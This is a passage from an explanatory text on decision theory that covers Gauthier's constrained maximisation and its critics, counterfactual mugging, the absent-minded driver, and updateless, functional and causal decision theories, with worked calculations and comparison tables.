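Nobody is fully transparent, and *translucency* is the degree to which others can detect an agent's disposition before they deal with it. In the 1975 paper, Gauthier argued that a constrained maximiser still does better than a straightforward one because only the constrained maximiser has some chance of making and carrying out an agreement. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) corrects this by pointing out that some chance of cooperating is not enough, since a constrained maximiser also risks trusting a cheat. If cooperating with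 an undetected cheat is worth 0, the chance of detecting a cheat multiplied by the value of cooperation must exceed the value of non-cooperation. With the neighbours' payoffs, a constrained maximiser would have to detect more than half of the cheats.

### How much translucency is enough?

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier gives a fuller condition, which also depends on how common constrained maximisers are. Let $p$ be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Otherwise both defect. Let $q$ be the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to detect a straightforward one, who then exploits her. She meets her own kind with probability $r$, so her expected utility is

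$$r[p u'' + (1-p)u'] + (1-r)(1-q)u' = u' + rp(u''-u') - (1-r)q u'.$$

A straightforward maximiser gets 1 when it exploits someone and $u'$ otherwise:

$$r[q + (1-q)u'] + (1-r)u' = u' + rq(1-u').$$

The constrained maximiser does better when $rp(u''-u')$ is greater than $rq(1-u') + (1-r)qu'$. Dividing both sides by $rq(u''-u')$ gives

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-u'}{u''-u'} + \frac{(1-r)u'}{r(u''-u')}.$$

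The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting a cooperator with the gain from cooperating honestly. The hitchhiker case had a threshold of the same form, which set how much more likely payers must be than non-payers to get a ride. The second term, which has no counterpart in that case, covers the losses a constrained maximiser suffers when cheats deceive her, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

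With $u' = 1/3$ and $u'' = 2/3$, the first term is 2 and the second is $(1-r)/r$. If half the population are constrained maximisers ($r = 1/2$), the two terms add up to a threshold of 3, so constrained maximisers do better only if they are more than three times as likely to recognise one another as to be exploited by a straightforward maximiser.

| Share of constrained maximisers ($r$) | $p/q$ must exceed |
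|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.11 |
| 0.75 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 101 |

At $r = 1/2$, recognition chances of $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.2$ give both kinds of agent an expected utility of exactly 0.4. Increasing $p$ to 0.8 raises the constrained maximiser's to 0.433 and leaves the straightforward one's at 0.4. If $p/q$ is 2 or less, the constrained maximiser cannot do better than the straightforward one, however many other constrained maximisers there are.

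The threshold also depends on the payoffs. With $r$ still at 1/2, it is 1.25 if mutual cooperation is worth 0.9 and mutual defection 0.1, but 10 if they are worth 0.6 and 0.5. It is always above 1, because exploiting a cooperator yields more utility than cooperating with one. An agent that cannot tell the two types apart therefore never gains by being constrained.

So the argument doesn't show that constrained maximisation is always better. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, describes the rest of Gauthier's case as informal speculation about how translucent people are and how many of them are constrained maximisers. Gauthier accepts that constrained maximisation would have no advantage in a world of straightforward maximisers.

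The formula also leaves out cases where one constrained maximiser recognises another who fails to recognise her, so that she cooperates while the other defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) refines Gauthier's argument to allow for this accidental exploitation and examines what values the translucency parameters can take.

Suppose that each constrained maximiser has an independent 0.7 chance of recognising another, and a 0.2 chance of mistaking a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one. Two constrained maximisers then recognise each other with probability 0.49, so Gauthier's ratio is 0.49/0.2, or 2.45, which is below the threshold of 3. But his formula gives both of them 1/3 when only one recognises the other. In fact, the one who recognises the other cooperates and gets 0, while the other defects and gets 1, for an average of 1/2. With this corrected, constrained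 maximisers average 0.417 and straightforward ones 0.4. One-sided recognition raises the constrained maximisers' average here because the one who gains is also a constrained maximiser.

### Why two constrained maximisers might not cooperate

The official definition of a constrained maximiser doesn't guarantee that two of them will cooperate when they recognise each other, as assumed so far. Each will cooperate if she expects the other to, and each knows this about the other, but that is consistent with both defecting as well as with both cooperating. If each thinks the other is 40 percent likely to cooperate, both will defect, and both will have been right to doubt the other. Mintoff, who credits the point to several critics including Sobel, compares them to two people who each wait for the other to make the first move.

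One repair defines a constrained maximiser as an agent who cooperates with anyone she believes to be a constrained maximiser. Transparent agents of this kind do cooperate with each other, but the definition is circular because it uses the term it defines, and it gives no independent way to identify constrained maximisers.

The philosopher Richmond Campbell looked for an independent way to identify constrained maximisers, and suggested that they are ready to return cooperation when they move second. Suppose one of two neighbours is trustworthy but suspicious. He would disarm if he saw the other do it first, but he stays armed out of fear when both must choose at once. Under a version of Campbell's definition that Mintoff considers, a constrained maximiser must disarm even though she knows that this neighbour won't, whereas Gauthier meant her to protect herself in this situation.

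Another approach lets players choose strategies that depend on each other's strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a hierarchy of such games devised by Nigel Howard. In one of them, one player adopts the rule "imitate the other", and the second adopts "cooperate with an imitator and defect against anyone else". Both cooperate, and neither could do better by switching rules. But the hierarchy doesn't determine who should adopt which rule, or why either player should expect the other to keep to a rule when breaking it would benefit them.

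Constrained maximisers may also fail to cooperate because of the fairness test. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 0.4 to each player and mutual defection 0.3. They would do better to toss a coin and let the winner defect while the loser cooperates, which gives each an expected 0.5. Mintoff, citing Sobel, notes that in dilemmas like this the coin toss would be the reasonable bargain. If the players have no coin that both can see, plain mutual cooperation may fall too far short of the fair bargain to pass the test. Both would then defect and get 0.3 instead of 0.4.

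### Rational choosers or fixed rule-followers?

Gauthier's calculation treats $r$ as a fact about the world, like the chance of rain. Franssen argues that the calculation therefore applies only to one agent entering a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational agents face each other, each must work out which disposition the other will choose. Franssen finds that both will choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions.

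Mintoff makes the related objection that Gauthier says players in a prisoner's dilemma should treat each other's acts as responsive to their own reasoning, but lets them treat each other's dispositions as fixed. Sobel also asks what happens if an agent believes that some other people's dispositions depend on its own.

The difficulty is visible even if we grant Gauthier the recognition chances. Let $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, and let two agents each choose a disposition before they meet. Each one's expected utility is:

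| | Other is constrained | Other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Straightforward | 0.47 | 0.33 |

An agent should be constrained if it expects the other to be constrained, and straightforward if it expects the other to be straightforward. Game theorists call this kind of game a *stag hunt*, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Here, being constrained is the better choice if the other agent will choose it with a probability above 1/3, but the payoffs don't determine that probability. Choosing dispositions has turned a game in which defecting is always better into one in which the better choice depends on trust, which is progress but less than Gauthier wanted.

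With full transparency, this problem disappears. Nobody can exploit a constrained maximiser, so $q$ is 0, and she gets at least as much as a straightforward maximiser whoever she meets. Franssen's objection is therefore strongest in the realistic case, where cheats sometimes succeed. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* adds that in this case the players must be good at detecting dispositions, and how good each of them is must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

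Gauthier describes the choice of a disposition as a "heuristic device". Nobody need actually have chosen the disposition, because what matters is whether having it maximises utility. Mintoff replies that the same difficulty arises again, because the value of having a disposition also depends on what other people are like. He still thinks the idea is essentially sound, and tries to rebuild it by assuming that each agent works out what the other rationally ought to do.

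### Other kinds of agent

Gauthier compares only two dispositions, and the comparison can change when the population contains others. An *unconditional cooperator* cooperates with everybody, even people who defect. A constrained maximiser who meets one expects cooperation, so under the official definition she cooperates too and gets 2/3, while a straightforward maximiser defects and gets 1.

Suppose everyone is transparent, and the population is 30 percent constrained maximisers, 40 percent unconditional cooperators and 30 percent straightforward maximisers. Constrained maximisers average 0.57 and straightforward maximisers 0.6. With these payoffs, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones only if they outnumber unconditional cooperators, no matter how well people can read each other.

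A more selective agent would beat both. The philosopher Peter Danielson favours *reciprocal cooperation*, which means cooperating only with someone who would cooperate if you did and defect if you didn't. A reciprocal cooperator works with constrained maximisers but exploits unconditional cooperators, and so averages 0.7 in the same population. Gauthier recommends whichever disposition brings the most utility, so by his reasoning Danielson's agent would be the better choice. Many readers will find that agent less moral than the constrained maximiser Gauthier set out to defend.

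Sobel (1996), in *Must Constrained Maximizers Be Uncharitable?*, argues that the official definition of constrained maximisers does not require them to exclude straightforward maximisers from the benefits of cooperation. One of Sobel's examples is a three-person dilemma with two constrained maximisers and one straightforward one. If the two constrained maximisers cooperate and the third player defects, those two get 3 each. If everyone defects, those two get 2 each. Because 3 is more than 2, they pass the test in the second clause and cooperate, and the straightforward maximiser free-rides.

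If one of the two became straightforward, the other would expect only 1 from cooperating and would defect too, so both would get 2. Each of them therefore does better by staying constrained, while the third does better by being straightforward. Gauthier claimed that arrangements that fail to exclude straightforward maximisers would be ineffective. In this example the arrangement lasts without excluding the third player, and the best disposition differs between players.

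### What kind of thing is the disposition?

MacIntosh finds two incompatible pictures of the constrained maximiser in Gauthier's writings. In the first, her disposition is a permanent psychological mechanism, such as a strong habit or a hypnotically induced compulsion, which makes her cooperate whatever she prefers at the time. MacIntosh objects that her cooperation is then neither voluntary nor rational in Gauthier's own sense. In the second, she has acquired a strong preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. She then cooperates freely, but she is no longer constrained, because she most wants to cooperate.

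MacIntosh thinks these are the only two possibilities, and prefers the second. If the second is right, she is an act-by-act maximiser with new utilities, like the traveller who would feel too guilty to cheat the driver. She is also no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because her payoffs are different. Whether it can be rational to cooperate without such a change of preference is part of the larger dispute about whether a rational disposition makes the acts it produces rational.

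On Sugden's reading, a player can be a constrained maximiser without any change in her payoffs. He takes the payoffs in a game to represent what a player would prefer in decisions that involve no other rational agent. They don't determine by definition what she will do when she meets one, so it is not contradictory to hold that cooperation is rational in a prisoner's dilemma. A straightforward maximiser asks what *I* should do, given what I expect from others, whereas a constrained maximiser asks what *we* should do, and then does her part if she has assurance that the others will do theirs.

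Sugden calls this a form of *team reasoning*, and illustrates it with two footballers. One must pass and the other must run, at the same moment and without speaking. They have a 10 percent chance of scoring if both go left, an 11 percent chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. Right is the better plan, but a player who asks only what to do given what he expects his team-mate to do has no decisive reason to choose it, because right is good for him only if his team-mate goes right too. Players who ask what they should do together both go right. In most theories of team reasoning, the team pursues a single shared goal, but Gauthier's players keep their separate goals and look for the joint strategy they would have agreed on in a fair bargain.

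Gauthier applied constrained maximisation only to cases like the prisoner's dilemma, and held that ordinary individual reasoning could handle coordination problems like the footballers'. Sugden argues that he should have applied constrained maximisation to both. This would also help the two constrained maximisers who wait for each other. Each is willing to cooperate if the other will, so they too have a coordination problem, in which cooperating is the equivalent of the footballers going right.

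## How is an agent defined that chooses a whole policy and not single acts?

Sugden's footballers work out what they should do together, and each then plays their own part. A single agent can do much the same across the situations it might face. It works out which policy, meaning an assignment of actions to possible observations, would be best overall, and then takes the action that policy assigns to what it observes. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this *policy selection* and note that Gauthier advocated it in 1994.

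Here are the rules for choosing an act (left) and choosing a policy (right):

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_o P_a(o \mid x)\,U(o) \qquad\qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_o P_\pi(o)\,U(o)$$

The sum on the left is the expected utility of act $a$ after observation $x$, and $A$ is the set of acts now available. On the right, $\Pi$ is the set of policies the agent could have, and $P_\pi(o)$ is the *prior* probability of outcome $o$ if it has policy $\pi$, meaning the probability it assigns before it observes anything. $U(o)$ is the utility of the outcome, and "arg max" means the act or policy that makes the sum largest. After observing $x$, the act-by-act maximiser does $a^*(x)$, while the agent that chooses a whole policy does $\pi^*(x)$, the act its best policy assigns to $x$.

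The observation $x$ does not appear in the sum on the right. The policy-choosing agent uses what it sees to look up which act its policy prescribes, but it still counts outcomes that the observation has ruled out when it evaluates policies. Decision theorists call such an agent *updateless*.

"After each observation, do what now looks best" is itself a policy, so an updateless agent can always copy an act-by-act maximiser. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an act-by-act maximiser cannot always copy an updateless agent. The updateless agent therefore never does worse when judged from the prior, but this is true by definition, because it maximises expected utility from the prior.

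### Counterfactual mugging

Omega is an imaginary being that never lies and is very good at predicting people. It tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, it gives her 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, asks what she should do if Omega appears, explains all this, and tells her that the coin has landed tails.

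An act-by-act maximiser refuses. Paying costs her 100 dollars and brings her nothing, since Omega will never return. An updateless agent compares policies from before the toss, with utility equal to money:

$$EU(\text{pay}) = 0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950, \qquad EU(\text{refuse}) = 0.$$

She therefore pays. An act-by-act maximiser who knew of the game in advance would agree that paying is the better policy, and Nesov notes that she could sign a contract that fines her 1,000 dollars for refusing. But in his story she first hears of the game after the coin has landed. For this reason, LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls causal and evidential decision theory dynamically inconsistent here.

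Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. If Omega is right with probability $p$, a payer expects $5{,}000p - 50$ dollars and a refuser $5{,}000(1-p)$, so paying is better when $p$ is above 0.505. With perfect prediction, paying is still better by a dollar on average even if the coin has only a 1% chance of landing heads.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller's policy changed her chance of reaching the city, and she had already received the ride she was paying for when she paid. In counterfactual mugging, the chance of tails is one half whatever the agent is like, and an agent who pays has received nothing. Her policy for tails matters only because it affects what she receives on heads. The subscript in $P_\pi(o)$ is the whole policy because what the agent can expect after one observation may depend on what she would have done after another.

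### The absent-minded driver

A driver who cannot remember whether she has already passed the first of two identical junctions also faces this conflict, although nobody is predicting her and her preferences never change. In the version by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, she gets a payoff of 0 if she turns off at the first junction, 4 if she turns off at the second, and 1 if she drives past both.

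Because the junctions look the same, her policy can only be a single probability $p$ of continuing. Before she sets out, its expected utility is

$$EU(p) = (1-p)\times 0 + p(1-p)\times 4 + p^2 \times 1 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The expected payoff is highest where its slope, $4 - 6p$, is zero, so the best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which yields 4/3. Always turning yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, so she does better by randomising.

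Now suppose she has adopted this policy and finds herself at a junction. She always reaches the first junction but reaches the second only two times in three, so she might believe with probability 3/5 that she is at the first. If she then picks a new $p$, assuming that she will also use it at any later junction, she expects

$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3p),$$

which is highest at $p = 1/3$. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at both junctions gets only 1 on average.

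She could instead choose only for the junction she is at, and expect to continue with probability 2/3 at the other. If she is at the first junction, continuing is worth 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2 and turning is worth 0. If she is at the second, continuing is worth 1 and turning is worth 4. If she assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first junction and 2/5 to the second, both acts are worth 1.6, so she has no reason to depart from her policy. This result depends on those probabilities. If she thought the two junctions equally likely, turning would be worth 2 and continuing 1.5, so she would turn at the first junction and get 0.

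### Updateless decision theory

The computer engineer Wei Dai set out the first version of updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in 2009. The agent is a program that receives an input and returns an output. The world is also a program, which may run the agent or something equivalent to it in several places. To choose an output for the input it has received, the agent works out how the whole world program would run if the agent returned each possible output.

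Counterfactual mugging then becomes a short program with two branches. On tails, the world runs the agent with the input "tails" and deducts 100 dollars if it pays. On heads, the world runs Omega's prediction of the agent's output for the same input and adds 10,000 dollars if the predicted output is to pay. The agent's output for "tails" affects both branches, and the agent counts both even after receiving that input.

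McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule out formally. For an input $X$, the agent returns the output $Y$ that maximises

$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X, Y, E)\, U(E).$$

Here $E$ is a complete history of what the world programs do, and $U(E)$ is its utility. $M(X,Y,E)$ is the probability that this history occurs if the agent returns $Y$ whenever it receives $X$. Dai calls $M$ a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works.

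This first version is already updateless, but it chooses only one act at a time. That can fail when several instances of the agent have to coordinate. Suppose two copies of a program are in separate rooms, one shown the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each presses button A or button B, and they win 10 if they press different buttons. Neither copy has a reason to favour either button, because the better choice depends on what the other copy presses. If both break the tie by pressing A, they win nothing.

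Dai's later version, UDT1.1, chooses the whole map $f$ from inputs to outputs:

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\, U(E).$$

Of the four maps, the two that assign the same button to both numbers are worth 0, while "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are each worth 10. Both copies run the same search and break the tie between the two best maps in the same way, so they choose the same map and press different buttons. *UDT1.01*, the opening post of a forum series on making the theory computable, compares the agent's possible situations to players in a game who all want the same thing. Each player can make the best choice given what the others do, and the group can still miss the best result.

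An updateless agent can still learn from experience. Dai gives the example of a program that must state the probability of red before each draw from an urn with five red and five white balls, and is scored on its accuracy. The best map from past draws to predictions gives the share of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same answers. The agent reaches them without updating because its predictions after one sequence of draws do not affect its score after any other.

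### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* describes a similar agent using causal graphs, which have a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, a causal decision theorist sets the node for that act directly, written $do(\text{act} = a)$, and recalculates only the act's effects. A functional decision theorist instead sets the node for the output of her decision procedure, so anything else that runs the same procedure, or accurately models it, changes too.

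Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are working, they must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence* and distinguish it from mere correlation, as when both calculators happen to be pink and painting one green would not change the other's colour.

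Their published formula picks a single act, as Dai's first version does:

$$FDT(x) = \arg\max_{a \in A} E\big[U \mid do(\text{output on } x = a)\big].$$

$E$ stands for expected value. The original notation also lists the agent's probabilities and its graph as inputs. The observation $x$ only determines which output the agent is choosing, and the agent doesn't condition on having observed $x$. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that compares policies, which matters in some problems with several agents.

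It is hard to say what the $do$ in this formula means. A fixed procedure with a fixed input has only one possible output, so asking what would happen if it returned something else is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an agent that avoids the question by searching for proofs of the form "if the procedure selects this policy, then that outcome follows". But anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof that the procedure will not select some policy also yields a proof that selecting it would lead to the best possible outcome. The search may therefore recommend a policy for a bad reason. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that no fully satisfactory account of such suppositions exists.

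### Two independent questions

Updateless and functional decision theory both differ from causal decision theory in that they do not condition on observations and they count effects that the act does not physically cause. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates these two differences.

A *mechanised* causal graph has an extra node for each variable, representing the rule that governs it. An agent's act $D$ therefore has a companion node $\tilde{D}$, the decision rule, which fixes what the agent does after each observation. A good predictor responds to $\tilde{D}$. One can then ask whether an agent chooses $D$ given what it has observed or chooses $\tilde{D}$ without conditioning on anything:

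| | Chooses an act, given $x$ | Chooses a decision rule from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $E[U \mid D = d,\ x]$ | $E[U \mid \tilde{D} = \pi]$ |
| Causal or functional | $E[U \mid do(D = d),\ x]$ | $E[U \mid do(\tilde{D} = \pi)]$ |

An agent can count the effects of its choice in an evidential, causal or functional way. The functional way uses the causal formula in a graph where the agent's choice also determines the choices of its copies.

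Newcomb's problem and two related problems show what difference each answer makes. In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces an open box containing 1,000 dollars and a closed box, and she can take both or only the closed one. The closed box contains 1,000,000 dollars if a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time expected her to take only that box. In transparent Newcomb, she can see into both boxes before choosing, and the predictor has filled the second box if he expected her to leave the 1,000 dollars on seeing it full. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two programs with identical source code play each other.

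| Theory | Conditions on observations? | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | yes | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | yes | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Functional, with updating | yes | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | no | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | no | one box | one box | defect |
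| Functional | no | one box | one box | cooperate |

In transparent Newcomb, only the updateless theories recommend leaving the 1,000 dollars when the other box is full. An agent who would take both boxes usually finds the other box empty, and expects 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 dollars. An agent who would leave the 1,000 dollars if the other box is full, but take them if it is empty, expects 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 dollars.

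In the twin dilemma, the players observe nothing relevant before they choose, so being updateless makes no difference. A causal agent that chooses its decision rule still defects, because physically changing its own rule would not change its twin's. So an agent can choose whole policies without accepting any unusual claim about logic or copies. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* defends a policy-based causal decision theory and argues that refusing to condition on some observations is a virtue in an agent that needs to give reliable assurances.

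MacDermott and colleagues stress that to act as it would have wanted to precommit, an agent must both choose a rule and stop conditioning on what it has observed. Suppose the hitchhiker compares the rules "pay" and "don't pay" at the cash machine, taking it as given that she has arrived. She will still choose "don't pay", because it leaves her 1,000 dollars richer than paying.

Choosing rules also requires describing the problem carefully. In transparent Newcomb, an agent might take one box if the million is missing and both if it is there. If the predictor has to forecast what she will actually do and fill the box accordingly, he will always be wrong about her. The difficulty goes away if he predicts only what she would do on seeing a full box, because her rule determines that.

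The theories also differ in how an agent could learn the probabilities it needs. An evidential agent can watch similar agents and record what they did and what they got. A causal agent needs a randomised trial that assigns acts to agents in a way the predictor could not foresee, and an updateless causal agent needs one that assigns decision rules. MacDermott and colleagues write that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent using functional decision theory could find out what it needs to know. They suggest updateless evidential decision theory as an adequate substitute for most purposes.

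### Getting the best policy from causal decision theory

The absent-minded driver had no reason to depart from the best policy when she assigned probability 3/5 to being at the first junction. A causal decision theorist might hope to handle predictors in the same way. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating the agent, the agent cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. Suppose she thinks each is equally likely, and cares about the real agent's winnings either way. If she is simulated, leaving the 1,000 causes the predictor to put a million in the box. If she is real, leaving it costs her 1,000. Ordinary causal reasoning then favours leaving it, by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500.

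In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far this approach extends. Piccione and Rubinstein had already shown that it works when everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent. Each copy assigns a probability to being in each place, in proportion to the number of copies it expects there. The best policy ex ante is then always one of those that causal decision theory allows.

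Other people and predictors are rarely exact copies. Cooper and colleagues therefore describe each of them by a *dependence function*, which gives the probability of their acts for every policy the agent might have. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. If Dorothea cooperates with probability $p$, Theodora cooperates with probability

$$F(p) = \tfrac{1}{6} + 2p^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}p^3.$$

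Theodora would behave in exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority five times in six, and otherwise did the opposite. Theodora chooses twice, so there are six simulated choices for Dorothea's one real choice. Dorothea should then assign a probability of only 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

When every dependence function is differentiable, meaning it has no jumps or sharp corners, Cooper and colleagues can always find beliefs about location that make the best policy acceptable to a causal decision theorist, even where no literal simulation would fit. Other policies may be acceptable too, so the agent may not choose the best one. For some dependence functions with jumps, no reasonable set of such beliefs always works. A dependence function has a jump if, for example, a predictor rewards only agents that are certain to cooperate and gives nothing to those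 that cooperate with probability 0.999.

This method can also remove the disagreement in counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega runs a copy of the agent to make its prediction if the coin lands heads, and asks the real agent if it lands tails. An agent who hears "tails" may then think she is equally likely to be the copy or the real agent. If she cares about the real agent's money, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 to her. She therefore pays even as an act-by-act maximiser, because she no longer takes Omega's announcement as proof that the coin landed tails.

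### Where does the prior come from?

The main drawback of defining an agent by its policy is that the definition needs a prior, which the agent's situation does not determine. An act-by-act maximiser also starts from a prior, but it can correct that prior with evidence. An updateless agent that starts from a bad prior will carry out a policy that is best only by that prior, even after it has seen that the prior was wrong.

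Even in counterfactual mugging, the value of paying depends on the choice of prior. Paying has an expected value of 4,950 dollars under a prior that gives heads and tails equal chances, but it loses 100 dollars under a prior that includes the fact that this coin lands tails. Nesov stipulates that the toss is deterministic, so the equal chances reflect only the agent's ignorance of the result. Someone therefore has to decide how much knowledge to leave out of the prior.

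The prior must also cover beings the agent has not met. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose that an agent will meet No-mega with probability $n$, and otherwise Omega, who then tosses the coin. A policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4{,}950(1-n)$ dollars, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10{,}000n$ dollars. Paying is better only if $n$ is below about 0.33. When Omega appears, an ordinary Bayesian would conclude that No-mega is not coming. An updateless agent keeps using the original $n$, so whether it pays Omega depends on how likely it originally thought it was to meet No-mega instead.

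For a causal decision theorist, the time at which the prior begins also matters. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor in Newcomb's problem who bases his forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. No policy she adopts later can affect that forecast, so causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes at every point in her life.

Dai originally proposed making the prior as broad as possible, with preferences over every mathematical structure. That would require a way to reason under mathematical uncertainty, which Dai left open. *UDT1.01* objects that even in much smaller problems, the problem description contains a huge amount of information about the environment, and the theory doesn't explain where it came from. The number of policies to search is also enormous. With two acts, two possible observations at each step and ten steps, there are 1,023 points at which the agent might have to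 act, and so $2^{1023}$ policies, a number with 308 digits. No shortcut works for every environment, since there could always be one that rewards a single policy and punishes all the others. *UDT1.01* concludes that progress depends on restricting the environments to a class with enough structure for an agent to learn which one it is in.

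## Do all these names describe the same two agents?

These names describe more than two kinds of agent. An updateless agent needs a prior, a resolute agent needs a plan she has already made, and a constrained maximiser needs someone to cooperate with. All three would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, and naive and sophisticated agents would not, but in other problems agents within the same group choose differently.

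### Five agents in four problems

The table shows what each agent does at the last moment: at the cash machine, at the choice between 3,000 dollars for sure and an 80 percent chance of 4,000, and after Omega announces that the coin has landed tails. In the last column, the agent plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a stranger, with the armed neighbours' payoffs. Neither player can read the other, and neither player's choice is evidence about the other's. The gambler prefers the gamble beforehand but prefers the sure sum when the moment to choose arrives.

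| | Parfit's hitchhiker | Common-ratio gamble | Counterfactual mugging | Unreadable stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | walks away, having meant to pay | takes the 3,000, having meant to gamble | refuses | defects |
| Sophisticated | walks away, as she foresaw | takes the 3,000, as she foresaw | refuses | defects |
| Resolute | pays | gambles | pays only if she planned to before the toss | defects |
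| Constrained maximiser | pays, if the price is fair enough | not covered | not covered | cooperates if she thinks the stranger is more than 50 percent likely to |
| Updateless | pays | not covered | pays | defects |

The naive and sophisticated agents choose the same final act in every column, but they prepare differently. Only the sophisticated agent would buy an enforceable contract in the desert, because the naive one believes she will pay without it. The other three agree only about the hitchhiker, and even that agreement depends on the price.

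Suppose that dollars measure utility for both people and that the ride costs the driver nothing. They then have 1,000,000 dollars to divide, and Gauthier's fair bargain splits it equally, at a price of 500,000. The traveller does much better than this at a price of 1,000. At 900,000, she would keep only a fifth of her fair share, so a constrained maximiser, as officially defined, is no longer disposed to pay, and a driver who could see this would leave her in the desert. A resolute or updateless traveller would still pay, because with a driver who is right 99 percent of the time, a plan to pay 900,000 is worth 99,000 and a plan to refuse is worth 10,000.

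In the common-ratio gamble, a constrained maximiser has nobody to cooperate with. The updateless agent's definition doesn't apply either, because it uses expected utility, which this gambler's preferences violate. If the definition were extended to score policies with her own weights, she would gamble, as she prefers to beforehand.

In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. A resolute agent has no earlier plan to follow, and her best plan now is to keep her 100 dollars. If she had heard of the game the day before, she would have planned to pay. An updateless agent pays whether or not she heard of the game before the coin landed.

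A constrained maximiser has no agreement with Omega. Even if we treat Omega's rule as an agreement, Gauthier's test gives no clear answer. She cooperates only if she expects more than she would get if nobody cooperated. Before the toss, cooperating is worth 4,950 dollars against 0, but after tails it is worth −100 against 0, and the definition doesn't settle which comparison she should make. The test is clear in the hitchhiker case, because she still passes it with everything she knows at the cash machine, where she compares 999,000 with dying in the desert.

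Against the stranger, the constrained maximiser differs from the others because Gauthier's test can lead her to cooperate even though defecting would bring her more. Gauthier's argument gives her no reason to be a constrained maximiser here, since the stranger cannot detect her disposition. The resolute agent defects because no plan of hers affects what the stranger does.

The updateless agent's choice depends on the assumption that the two decisions are unconnected. Suppose instead that, with probability $s$, the stranger reasons exactly as she does, and otherwise chooses independently. If she takes that connection into account, cooperating is better by $(2s-1)/3$, so she cooperates when $s$ is above 1/2. An act-by-act maximiser who follows evidential decision theory could do the same. The terms "naive", "sophisticated" and "resolute" don't specify how an agent treats such connections.

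### What lies behind the disagreements

The agents evaluate different things. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) uses the term *evaluative focal point* for whatever a theory assesses, such as acts, rules or characters. A theory is direct about acts if it judges them by their own consequences, and indirect if it judges them by whether they conform to something else, such as the best set of rules. The sophisticated agent judges acts directly. The resolute agent judges plans directly, and her later acts only by whether they belong to the chosen plan. The updateless agent does the same with policies. Gauthier's theory has two focal points, because a constrained maximiser assesses joint strategies, while Gauthier assesses dispositions when he argues for becoming one.

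They also judge from different positions, though both judge "ex ante". A resolute agent is loyal to an earlier self, because she relies on what she believed and wanted at her first decision point. An updateless agent relies on a prior that may not match her beliefs at any time. In Nesov's story, for example, she never knew the rules of the game without also knowing how the coin had landed.

This affects how each one follows through. The resolute agent has to remember her plan and, on one reading of McClennen, act against her present preference. The updateless agent need never have committed herself to anything. She can forget every earlier calculation and work out the best policy again, and she will get the same answer because her prior has not changed. The constrained maximiser acts from a settled disposition, or from a new preference if MacIntosh is right. She is the only one of the three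 whose definition makes her act depend on what she expects others to do. An updateless agent can adopt a policy of cooperating only with cooperators, but she will just as readily exploit someone who cooperates with everybody.

### Two proposals for new names

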